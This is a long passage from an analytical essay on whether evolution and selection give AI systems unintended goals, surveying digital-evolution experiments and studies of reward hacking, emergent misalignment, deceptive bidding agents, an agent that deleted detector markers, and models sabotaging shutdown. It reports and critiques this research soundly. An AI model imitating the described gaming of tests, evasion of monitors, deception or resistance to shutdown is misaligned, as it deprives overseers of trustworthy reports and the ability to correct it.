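David Ackley and Michael Littman (1991) left the search for good rewards to evolution, whereas Singh and colleagues did the searching themselves. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes Ackley and Littman's simulation in detail. Creatures moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. Nobody scored the creatures, which died if they ran out of energy or a predator caught them, and reproduced if they stored enough energy.

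Each creature had two small neural networks. Its evaluation network rated how good its present situation was, and its genes fixed this network for life. Its action network determined where it moved. The genes set only the starting weights of the action network, and the creature then learned from whether each move raised the evaluation network's rating. The evaluation network worked like an inherited taste, so a creature that rated being near food highly would learn to approach it.

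Ackley and Littman compared how long populations survived. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longest, followed closely by those that could only learn. Populations that could only evolve died out much sooner.

In early generations, the genes for rating food stayed nearly the same across the population, while those for the first movements varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman took this to mean that early creatures had to learn to approach food and therefore needed to like it, while later ones approached it by instinct. Liking food then mattered less, so the genes for it could vary. Biologists call this replacement of learning by instinct the Baldwin effect.

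This experiment suggests that an inherited goal lasts only while behavior depends on it. A creature that approaches food by instinct could stop liking food without any immediate effect on its survival. If the food later moved or changed, the creature would have no liking for it to guide new learning. The behavior of a long-evolved system may therefore be a poor predictor of what the system would learn to do in new conditions.

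### The argument from evolution to AI

Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed the argument that AI training could also produce unintended goals in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal a mesa-optimizer. The inner alignment problem is to make its goal match the one it was trained for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the argument a popular and far more pessimistic form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its steps are roughly these:

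1. Training keeps whatever scores well, regardless of what the system is pursuing.
2. On hard and varied tasks, the systems that score well will include some that pursue goals, because planning works in situations where fixed habits fail.
3. Many goals lead to equally high scores in training, so a system will probably end up with a different goal from the one its developers had in mind.
4. When the system gets new options, it will act on this difference, as people did when they invented contraception.
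5. If the system is much more capable than people, they will be unable to correct it.

Yudkowsky and Soares express the first step by saying that AI is grown rather than crafted. This fairly describes how trained AI differs from engineered AI, and it doesn't depend on comparing training with evolution.

The human case matters mainly for steps 3 and 4, because it shows that a search for one thing has produced capable minds that want other things. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, since it is one example from one kind of search. The number of possible goals doesn't determine how often it happens either, because training may find some goals much more easily than others. Hubinger and colleagues' argument requires only a serious risk, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect disaster, which requires every step to be close to certain. The last step also depends on whether such a system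 would seek power or protect itself, which is a separate dispute.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in two 2023 essays that evolution is a misleading model of training. Natural selection acts on genes, which build a brain that can learn and find some things rewarding. People then acquire most of their values during their own lives. Training adjusts a network's weights directly in response to its behavior, so Pope thinks it more closely resembles learning in a single lifetime. On this view, people like ice cream because they ate it and found it rewarding, and developers who don't want a model to like something can avoid rewarding it for that thing.

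Pope's argument explains why natural selection had to rely so heavily on proxies. Genes can't give an animal feedback on each decision, so they have to equip it in advance with tastes that usually help it survive and reproduce, whereas developers can give feedback throughout training. But Langosco and colleagues' agent acquired a proxy goal from ordinary training alone. Developers also don't always know what they are rewarding. If they reward a program for passing tests, they may be rewarding it for cheating. The analogy with evolution is therefore a reason to look for proxy goals in trained systems, but experiments on training are much better evidence of how common those goals are.

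Alex Turner's "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022) disputes the common assumption that a reinforcement learner must want reward by definition. Turner pointed out that reward is a number the training procedure uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for picking up litter might come to pursue clean streets, or the act of grabbing litter, without representing the reward. This argument is right as a matter of definition and fits well with the idea of proxy goals, but it doesn't establish which goal the robot would acquire.

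Turner has since revised one of his reasons for doubting that trained systems would pursue reward. He had assumed that an agent wouldn't know about reward early in training, when its goals were forming. But language models learn about reward from text before their reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably prefers getting reward to completing its tasks.

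A third reply is that developers can inspect and retrain their models. Nobody inspected early humans for a desire to have descendants, but a company can test a model in unusual situations, examine its internals and correct the problems it finds. This advantage could prevent many failures. It is weakest against what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment, in which a model with a different goal knows it is in training and behaves well to avoid being changed. Retraining can also fail in less dramatic ways. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four settings with loopholes, such as a score that the model could alter. Some models exploited the loophole more often while their normal scores held steady or improved, and some of the shortcuts became harder to remove once the models had learned them.

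### Models that learned to cheat

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL". The paper gives striking evidence that training can change more than developers intended. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The researchers first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One way to cheat was to make the program exit with a success signal before any test had run.

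When the model learned to cheat, its behavior also got worse on every misalignment measure the team used, although they hadn't trained it to misbehave in those other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Half of its answers to simple questions about its goals involved reasoning about how to appear safer than it was. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad bad behavior emergent misalignment.

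After ordinary safety training on chat-like conversations, the model behaved well in similar conversations but was still misaligned when it acted as an agent on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misalignment was 75 to 90 percent lower. This is probably because models learn from human writing that cheats tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. Training that strengthens cheating then also strengthens those other traits, unless the cheating is permitted.

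Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main effect with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and hinted at how to cheat. They then measured misalignment with several tests, including one in which the model learned that a company was about to install a system for detecting misaligned AI, and had information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned, but those that had permission to cheat did not. Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from giving permission, so the remedy may depend on the model or the setting.

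Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude to reward hacking before it learned to cheat. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when they argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how further training will change those values.

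These experiments made cheating unusually easy, since the researchers supplied hints and chose or built tasks with loopholes. They show that training can select for something broader than the behavior it rewards, but not how often normal training does so.

### Predicting motives from training

If goals depend on training in a regular way, researchers might be able to predict a system's goals before it meets a new situation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 298 small neural networks. Each network learned to find an object with a particular color and shape in a maze, and many went on to learn to find a second object. Brown and Young then put every network in 276 new settings, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

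The networks' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in the training had required consistent preferences between objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each network and used the scores to predict choices within pairs they had held back. In 89.7 percent of cases, they correctly predicted which object the network would choose more often. Values from the first stage of training also tended to survive the second.

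In their simple model, a network values an object by adding up the values it gives the object's features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red a value of 1 and cross a value of 1. If the next goal is a black cross, its total is already 1 because of the value given to cross, so training adds only 0.5 to black and 0.5 to cross. The final values are red 1, cross 1.5 and black 0.5. The network now values a red cross at 2.5 and a black cross at 2, so it tends to prefer the red one, even though it was last trained to find the black one.

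The real networks learned some features, especially shapes, more easily than others, and the full model allows for this. After Brown and Young fitted it to networks with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of networks with two stages reasonably well. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well. Language models are also very different from networks trained on mazes, and their goals may not be sums of a few features.

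It is hard to tell whether a language model wants to please its users or wants a high score, because both motives lead to the same behavior whenever pleasing users earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two motives by changing what models believed about the grader, the automatic process that scores their work. The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, none of which had received safety training.

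They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. These are the shares of cases in which they broke it:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
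|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training other models to please a particular party, such as users or the company's leaders, and the method correctly identified that party in short programming tasks. However, the trend in o3 varied from task to task. Both sets of documents also had the side effect of making the early version break its promise less often, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

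The result fits Samuelson and Swinkels's reasoning about limited and well-informed agents. A model that can work out what the grader wants has less need for a separate habit for each kind of task, and Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to favor this general strategy. But their test can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to get something else.

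Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several closely related things such a model might pursue. Another is being the version that developers decide to keep. Developers could test for a model that cares about reward by openly offering a high reward for bad behavior, which the model would accept, revealing its motive. This test could miss a model that cares about being kept, because that model would have a reason to refuse.

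### Whether a machine can have goals

Some biologists and philosophers think this discussion uses the word "goal" too loosely. Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in "How Organisms Come to Know the World" (2022) that only organisms have goals of their own. A bacterium constantly rebuilds its own parts, and those parts keep the whole bacterium going. If it fails to find food, it falls apart, so food is good for it whatever anyone else thinks. A program doesn't have to keep itself in existence, and its goals come from the people who made it.

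They add that organisms find new uses for things around them, and that nobody could list all these uses in advance. An engine block, for example, can serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut. They think an algorithm can work only with possibilities its makers have defined, so they conclude that no AI of the present kind could be a true agent.

Whether a machine maintains itself may be important for deciding whether anything matters to it, but is less useful for predicting what it will do. A chess program has no stake in the game, but its opponent should still expect it to defend its king. Brown and Young's networks had consistent preferences without any metabolism, and the training goal people chose did not fully determine those preferences. If a model blackmails someone to stop the installation of a monitoring system, the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model's goals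 are its own.

Trained models may also have something internal that partly plays the role of a stake. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* reports on models that learned to navigate an emotionally neutral maze. The researchers identified the patterns of internal activity that accompanied reward and punishment. When they added the punishment pattern during unrelated tasks, the models became uncertain, refused requests and kept going back over their work. The researchers interpret the pattern as an estimate of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that such an estimate isn't a need, since nothing happens to the model if the estimate is low.

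Wild AI would come closer to meeting their standard, because a variant that failed to keep itself going would disappear. Shkolnikov (2026) built a very small example in *Artificial Id*. Controllers with 20 adjustable numbers took turns steering a simulated body around a dish. Each controller had a limited lifetime, which ran down 20 times more slowly near food. When that lifetime ended, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the body. No controller received a reward or any instruction to look for food.

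In one version of the dish, the population evolved to follow a signal that showed the direction of food, and its time near food rose from 3.4 percent to between 68 and 86 percent in three runs. Shkolnikov then swapped the signal's left and right. Controllers that could no longer evolve steered away from the food and spent less than 1 percent of their time near it, while populations that kept evolving learned to use the reversed signal. Selection had produced food-seeking behavior without anyone stating a goal, but each controller followed a proxy that worked only while the signal kept its meaning.

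## What experiments with evolving programs and agents have found

In most experiments with evolving software, people have some influence over what spreads, though nobody scored the controllers that evolved to seek food. The experiments range from programs that copy themselves inside a closed block of memory, with nobody judging them, to a language-model agent that revises its own instructions and never reproduces.

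### Programs that nobody scored

In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, the closed world of self-copying programs that Boudry called a digital soup. Ray wrote the first program himself, in 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of memory of that size, copies itself there one instruction at a time and starts the copy. According to Ray (1995), 48 of the 80 instructions do nothing when they run. They form twelve patterns of four that mark places in the code, so a program can find its copying routine by searching for the right pattern.

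In Tierra, variation comes from random bit flips and copying errors. Every program gets turns on the processor. When memory fills up, Tierra deletes programs, mostly the oldest and those that make errors. A program's fitness is the number of descendants it leaves.

Parasites soon evolved. A mutation in one of the markers can make a program measure itself as 45 instructions long, so that it copies only its first 45. The short offspring has no copying routine, but its search for the marker continues into neighboring memory, finds the routine of a full-length program and runs it. Copying 45 instructions takes little more than half as long as copying 80, so parasites multiply quickly until hosts become scarce. Other types then evolved that resisted or exploited the existing ones:

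| Program | Typical length | How it gets copied |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbor's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Runs its own routine, which the early parasites can't use |
| Hyperparasite | 80 | Runs its own routine and also takes over parasites |
| Social hyperparasite | 61 | Needs similar programs next to it |
| Cheat | 27 | Exploits groups of social hyperparasites |

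When a parasite runs a hyperparasite's code, the code replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyperparasite's, so the parasite then spends its processor time copying the hyperparasite. After hyperparasites had driven out the parasites, most programs were close relatives. Some evolved to pass control back and forth and could no longer reproduce alone. Ray (1995) describes *cheaters*, programs that settled between these cooperators and captured control as it passed from one to the next. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he "had no idea" all these types would appear.

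Ray didn't choose the winners, but his rules strongly influenced which programs could win. Parasites were possible because he let programs run each other's code. Short programs also have an advantage if every program gets the same processor time. The shortest independent program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Programs of up to 23,000 instructions also appeared, but the large ones tended to die out quickly. Long runs of Tierra eventually stop producing major new types, so removing human goals is not enough to make evolution open-ended.

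Ray's experiment began with a program that could already copy itself. In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues began with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves. No program got a score. In about 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. They also arose when the researchers switched off random mutation, because programs altered each other as they ran.

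The takeover can be very fast. A self-copying program *S* that overwrites its partner *F* turns one copy into two:

*S* + *F* → 2*S*.

If this worked every time, the number of copies would double each round while other partners were plentiful. A single copy could therefore fill most of the population of 131,072 (2¹⁷) in roughly 17 rounds. Until the first such program appears, the population has plenty of variation but no reliable heredity, so selection in Lewontin's sense starts only when copying does.

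It is less clear how surprising the first self-copying program is. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that John Koza had already found self-copying programs in another computer language by random search. *BFF* (2026), a later paper on the system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used, credits a colleague with raising the point that such programs arise quickly by chance. The language also matters. No self-copying program arose in a language called SUBLEQ, although one the researchers wrote by hand could spread.

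### Rewards that people choose

Avida, a system inspired by Tierra, gives people more influence by letting them decide which computations earn extra processor time. Its programs copy themselves and compete for space. Richard Lenski and colleagues used it for "The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features" (2003). Each of their populations started from a 50-instruction program that could only copy itself. Random mutations changed, added or removed instructions.

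A program ran faster if it could perform any of nine logical operations on numbers. The speedup ranged from 2 times for the simplest operations to 32 times for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logical operation built into the programs was NAND, which writes 0 where both bits are 1 and 1 everywhere else. Making EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement.

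EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when Lenski and colleagues also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. The simpler operations had provided working parts that evolution could combine. In a lineage that the team traced in detail, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU cut the program's fitness by more than half.

Avida also produced a famous case of software that evolved to behave differently during a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) reports that Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to study how digital organisms cope with harmful mutations. To keep them from evolving faster replication, he made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

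Replication rates stayed level at first, then started to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. The test therefore recorded no improvement, even though the same organisms were replicating faster than ever in the main environment.

Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main one, so the organisms could not tell the two apart. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because some organisms now performed the tasks that sped them up only part of the time. An organism that did so half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing as slow, and could still speed up afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

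Ofria's system tested mutants and deleted those that looked fast, so the only fast mutants left were ones that looked slow during the test. The organisms didn't need to be aware of the test for this to happen.

In other cases that Lehman and colleagues collected, the score did not measure what people wanted. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, once had to fix a list-sorting program. It made the program always return an empty list, because the test counted an empty list as sorted. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, after which it and its rivals all received perfect scores.

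Misleading signals evolved as well. Researchers bred small robots to find food and avoid poison, and gave them blue lights they could switch on. Once some robots had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up near the poison.

These 32 stories are a self-described "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions. They show that such results occur in many kinds of system, but we can't infer from them how often.

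### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced random mutation with deliberate editing. Their system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwinian version tests changes instead of proving that they will help. It starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives the model tools and determines how it works through a task. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays the same throughout.

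An agent produces a child by examining records of its attempts at programming problems, proposing an improvement and editing a copy of its own code. The child then takes a programming test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents. The system favors parents that score well and have few children, but it can choose any agent in the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. It had gained a more precise editing tool and a step that makes several attempts and picks the best. The same changes raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19 to 59.5 percent. The agents improved less when the original agent made all the edits, or when every agent had to build on the latest version instead of drawing on the archive. As in the EQU lineage, some of the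 best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault. During long tasks, Claude sometimes wrote a fake record of using a tool, such as a report that all tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the agent's code inserted markers into the record whenever Claude really used a tool. If the markers turned up in Claude's own text, Claude was imitating the record.

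The highest possible score was 2. One agent reached 1.67 by making real progress on the fault. Another reached 2 after only two modifications. It removed the code that inserted the markers, despite instructions not to change them. Claude then had no markers to imitate, so the detector found none in its text.

The edit replaced the markers with a neater record of tool use, so it is hard to tell whether the agent was evading the check or reorganizing its code. Selection would work the same way in either case. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that agents cheated this way more often when the code was visible.

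As Boudry argued, this is still breeding, but some later systems leave more to the agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This is closer to biological fitness than an agent's own score is, but people still decide what counts as productive.

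### Agents that revise their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model agents that compete for contracts and then revise their strategies, using 50 bidding scenarios and six models. In one scenario, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500. A third agent plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A fourth, the auditor, compares the bidders' statements with the facts.

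After a session, a bidder reflects on why it won or lost and rewrites its instructions. These are the results when the instructions allowed bidders to misrepresent themselves:

| Model | Contracts won, before and after revision | Sessions with at least one false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 12% → 56% | 94% → 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 24% | 92% → 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% → 30% | 94% → 96% |
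| GPT-5 | 8% → 46% | 98% → 96% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 42% | 90% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% → 46% | 94% → 98% |

Before any revision, every model made false claims in at least 84 percent of sessions, even when the instructions didn't mention deception. Revision increased the share of deceptive statements, from 70 to 82 percent for Qwen in the setting that allowed deception. But the "evolution" was a single round of rewriting by one agent, with no population, inheritance or competition between variants to leave descendants.

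Ying and colleagues nevertheless call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. In biology, a strategy *S* is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative *T* can't spread in a population that uses *S*. If *E*(*X*, *Y*) is the payoff to a player using *X* against one using *Y*, this requires *E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*) or, if they are equal, *E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*). Testing this would mean introducing a few honest bidders into a population of deceivers and seeing whether they multiplied, but the experiment had no such population.

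The scenarios also favored dishonest bidders. Neither bidder for the online shop could truthfully meet the client's terms, and a bidder who lied never had to deliver the work or face the same client again. When the researchers told agents to win honestly in a smaller set of scenarios, Gemini won every contract, but the auditor still found deception in about 40 percent of its statements.

The figures also have problems. The starting win rates match those from sessions in which each bidder made a single proposal. In those sessions Qwen won 12 percent of contracts as the first bidder and 2 percent as the second, and the study doesn't explain what happened to the rest. With one statement per session, the share of deceptive sessions should equal the share of deceptive statements, but for Qwen these are 94 and 70 percent. The study is weak evidence about evolution, though it is decent evidence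 that these models lie readily when lying benefits them.

### Side effects of learning on the job

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for harmful side effects in agents whose model weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow) keep changing as they work. In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and wrote down strategies that had worked. It refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code before the three rounds, and 54.4 percent afterward with its notes in the prompt. When the researchers told it to treat the notes as references and not as rules, the refusal rate rose to 66.9 percent.

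The workflow experiment shows how such a side effect can arise. An automatic search for better programming results chose a workflow that wrote three answers and combined them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The combining step tended to favor the more detailed answer, which is useful for ordinary programs but dangerous when the request is for a malicious one.

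Changes could also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

Some of Shao and colleagues' tests involve no evolution. In one, agents only had to notice malicious code hidden in software from the internet, and the best agent refused it 7.3 percent of the time. The memory and workflow results fit Arthur's wider category of cumulative selection better, because each agent or search keeps what worked and builds on it, but they don't involve populations of self-copying agents.

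In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest that harm might accumulate when an agent keeps a change because it helped with one task, then reuses it where the conditions that made it safe no longer hold. They offer this as a possible mechanism and don't claim that usefulness and safety always conflict.

### A claimed limit on safe self-evolution

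In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of AI agents cannot continuously evolve itself in complete isolation and keep its safety unchanged. In their model, π\* is the probability distribution that an ideally safe system would have over possible outputs, and *P* is the agents' own distribution. The relative entropy between π\* and *P* measures how unsafe the agents are. In each round, the agents generate *N* samples of text and train on them. Isolation means that they receive no further information about π\*.

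Suppose that a particular safe response, such as refusing an unusual kind of request, has probability *p* in each sample. The chance that it appears in none of them is

(1 − *p*)^*N* ≤ *e*^(−*Np*).

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and 1,000 samples, the chance of missing the response is about 37 percent. Wang and colleagues assume that training makes the response less likely if neither it nor anything similar appears. If training halves *p*, the chance of missing the response in the next round rises to 61 percent. Rare safe responses can therefore disappear even though nobody selects against them.

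This is a plausible way for safety training to wear off, but it is not an impossibility proof. Under the general theorem behind it, an isolated system cannot gain information about π\*, but it might keep all it has. Deriving a decline requires also assuming that some safe responses become rare and that the system does nothing to maintain them. Agents that regularly rehearsed a stored list of refusals might avoid the decline without outside help. The formal result is that isolated self-evolution "typically" degrades safety, which is a weaker claim than the abstract's "impossible".

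Wang and colleagues also ran two self-evolving systems based on the small model Qwen3-8B for 20 rounds. One retrained its weights, and the average harmfulness of its answers to attack prompts rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The other accumulated memories, and its harmfulness rose more slowly, but it lost truthfulness faster. Ordinary further training can also weaken safety, so isolation may not have caused these changes. A fair test would compare these systems with similar ones that received outside corrections.

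Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents added to an invented religion called Crustafarianism and joined in on a post about destroying civilization. But people set up Moltbook's agents and can tell them what to post, so the agents aren't an isolated society.

### What carries over to advanced AI

Ofria's organisms, GenProg's empty lists and the agent that removed the markers all passed a check without having the property the researchers wanted. This requires only that variants differ and that some process keeps those that pass, so it should also apply to advanced AI, whether people or an open environment does the selecting.

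Advanced AI may also find such shortcuts sooner. A way of responding to Ofria's test inputs had to arise by chance through random mutation, whereas a language model can read code and work out what a change will do. But deliberate changes can also be easier to review. The Darwin Gödel Machine records each proposal and edit, so its makers could trace the missing markers to a particular modification.

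Parasites like Tierra's are less likely to evolve in the same form elsewhere, because Ray let every program run its neighbors' code, while ordinary operating systems largely keep programs out of each other's memory. Agents that share tools, notes or a computing budget would have other ways to exploit each other's work, but we can't tell from Tierra which of these would succeed.

We can learn even less about capable AI from the spontaneous origin of copying. Each additional byte that must have a particular value makes a program 256 times less likely to arise by chance, and the weights of a large language model fill many billions of bytes. A self-copier can be short enough to arise from random code, but a capable AI is far too long, so capable wild AI would almost certainly be feral.

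The experiments with capable models don't involve wild AI, because no population in them multiplies unsupervised. Tierra's programs do multiply unsupervised, but they are a few dozen instructions long. The argument that selection would make advanced AI selfish therefore has to rely partly on theory.

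## Whether selection would make AI selfish

People disagree about whether advanced AI would put its own survival or power ahead of human interests, largely because they disagree about where such drives come from. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think evolution produces them, so AI that didn't evolve will lack them. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom think almost any goal can produce them, even in engineered AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection is already shaping AI and will favor selfish variants.

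### Survival as a means to other goals

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Zador and LeCun describe intelligence as the ability to pursue goals, not the source of those goals. Animals try to survive because natural selection built that aim into their nervous systems. Our ancestors were often violent primates who used intelligence to gain rank, so we tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together. Orangutans and Asian elephants are also intelligent, but orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy.

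Elephants and orangutans are good evidence that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. But they do try to stay alive, so they can't show whether intelligence brings a desire to survive. The argument also has a gap, because a drive that comes from evolution could have other sources too.

Omohundro described another source of selfish behavior in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). His opening example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would resist being turned off, break into other machines and copy itself in order to play better chess. Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the tendency of systems with very different final goals to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the point about staying in operation as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Bostrom agrees with Zador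 and LeCun that intelligence can serve almost any final goal, and disagrees with them only about the means.

Suppose a delivery system's only goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible this year. If it runs all year, it will deliver 1,000. There is a 30 percent chance its owner will switch it off halfway through, after 500. If the system leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 500 = 850 parcels. If it gives up 20 deliveries to disable the switch, its expected total is 980. A system that ranks its options only by expected deliveries will therefore disable the switch, even though survival is not part of its goal.

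The system would disable its off switch only if it planned far enough ahead for the shutdown to matter, knew about the switch, had a way to disable it and had no other goal that outweighed the extra 130 parcels. Omohundro allowed for such goals by making an exception for AIs that people explicitly build to behave differently. Boudry objects more generally, in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), that the argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

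Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realize that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. He had been telling audiences about a chatbot that tried to copy itself to another server. But the testers had instructed the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and explained how it might copy itself, so the test is weak evidence of what a model would do without such instructions.

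Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran a better test in "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" (2025). They gave models simple tasks on a computer that was due to shut down before the tasks were finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, even when instructed not to interfere with it. They did so in up to 97 percent of runs, though the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

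Nobody had bred these models to survive shutdowns. They may have inferred that they needed to keep running, as Hinton would expect, or training may have rewarded them for getting past obstacles to finishing a task. Either way, AI can resist being switched off without an evolved survival instinct, a possibility that Zador and LeCun's argument leaves out.

### Hendrycks's argument

Zador and LeCun's reassurance also depends on AI staying outside natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it won't. His argument runs roughly as follows:

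1. There will be many AIs, with different goals, abilities and restrictions.
2. New AIs will resemble earlier ones, because developers copy and imitate what worked.
3. Some variants will spread more than others.
4. Natural selection will therefore act on AI, and competition between companies and between countries will make it strong.
5. Natural selection tends to favor selfish behavior, except under special conditions that reward cooperation.
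6. Those conditions will not hold between people and AIs that are far more capable than people.
7. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to be selfish towards people.

Selfish behavior here means behavior that spreads an AI's own information, often at the expense of others. It doesn't require intention. A male lion that kills another male's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, and genes that promote killing cubs spread whether or not the lion understands this advantage.

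The claims about variation and resemblance are easy to accept, because companies and armies want AIs for different jobs, and developers reuse code, data and designs. Hendrycks adds that products can evolve without reproducing biologically. When Microsoft dropped Internet Explorer, for example, it based the replacement on the same technology as Chrome, its most successful rival.

To show that selection follows, Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are exactly like their originals, the equation is

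Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*.

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is the number of copies a variant leaves, and *w̄* is the average number of copies. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if variants with more of the trait leave more copies.

Hendrycks imagines some companies telling their AIs "don't break the law" and less scrupulous companies telling theirs "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose half of all AIs are strict and half are lax, and let *z* be 0 for a strict AI and 1 for a lax one. The lax ones have more options and make more money, so they leave 1.2 copies each, while the strict ones leave 1. The covariance between *z* and the number of copies is then 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the lax share rises by 0.05/1.1, from 50 to 54.5 percent. After 20 generations it is about 97 percent.

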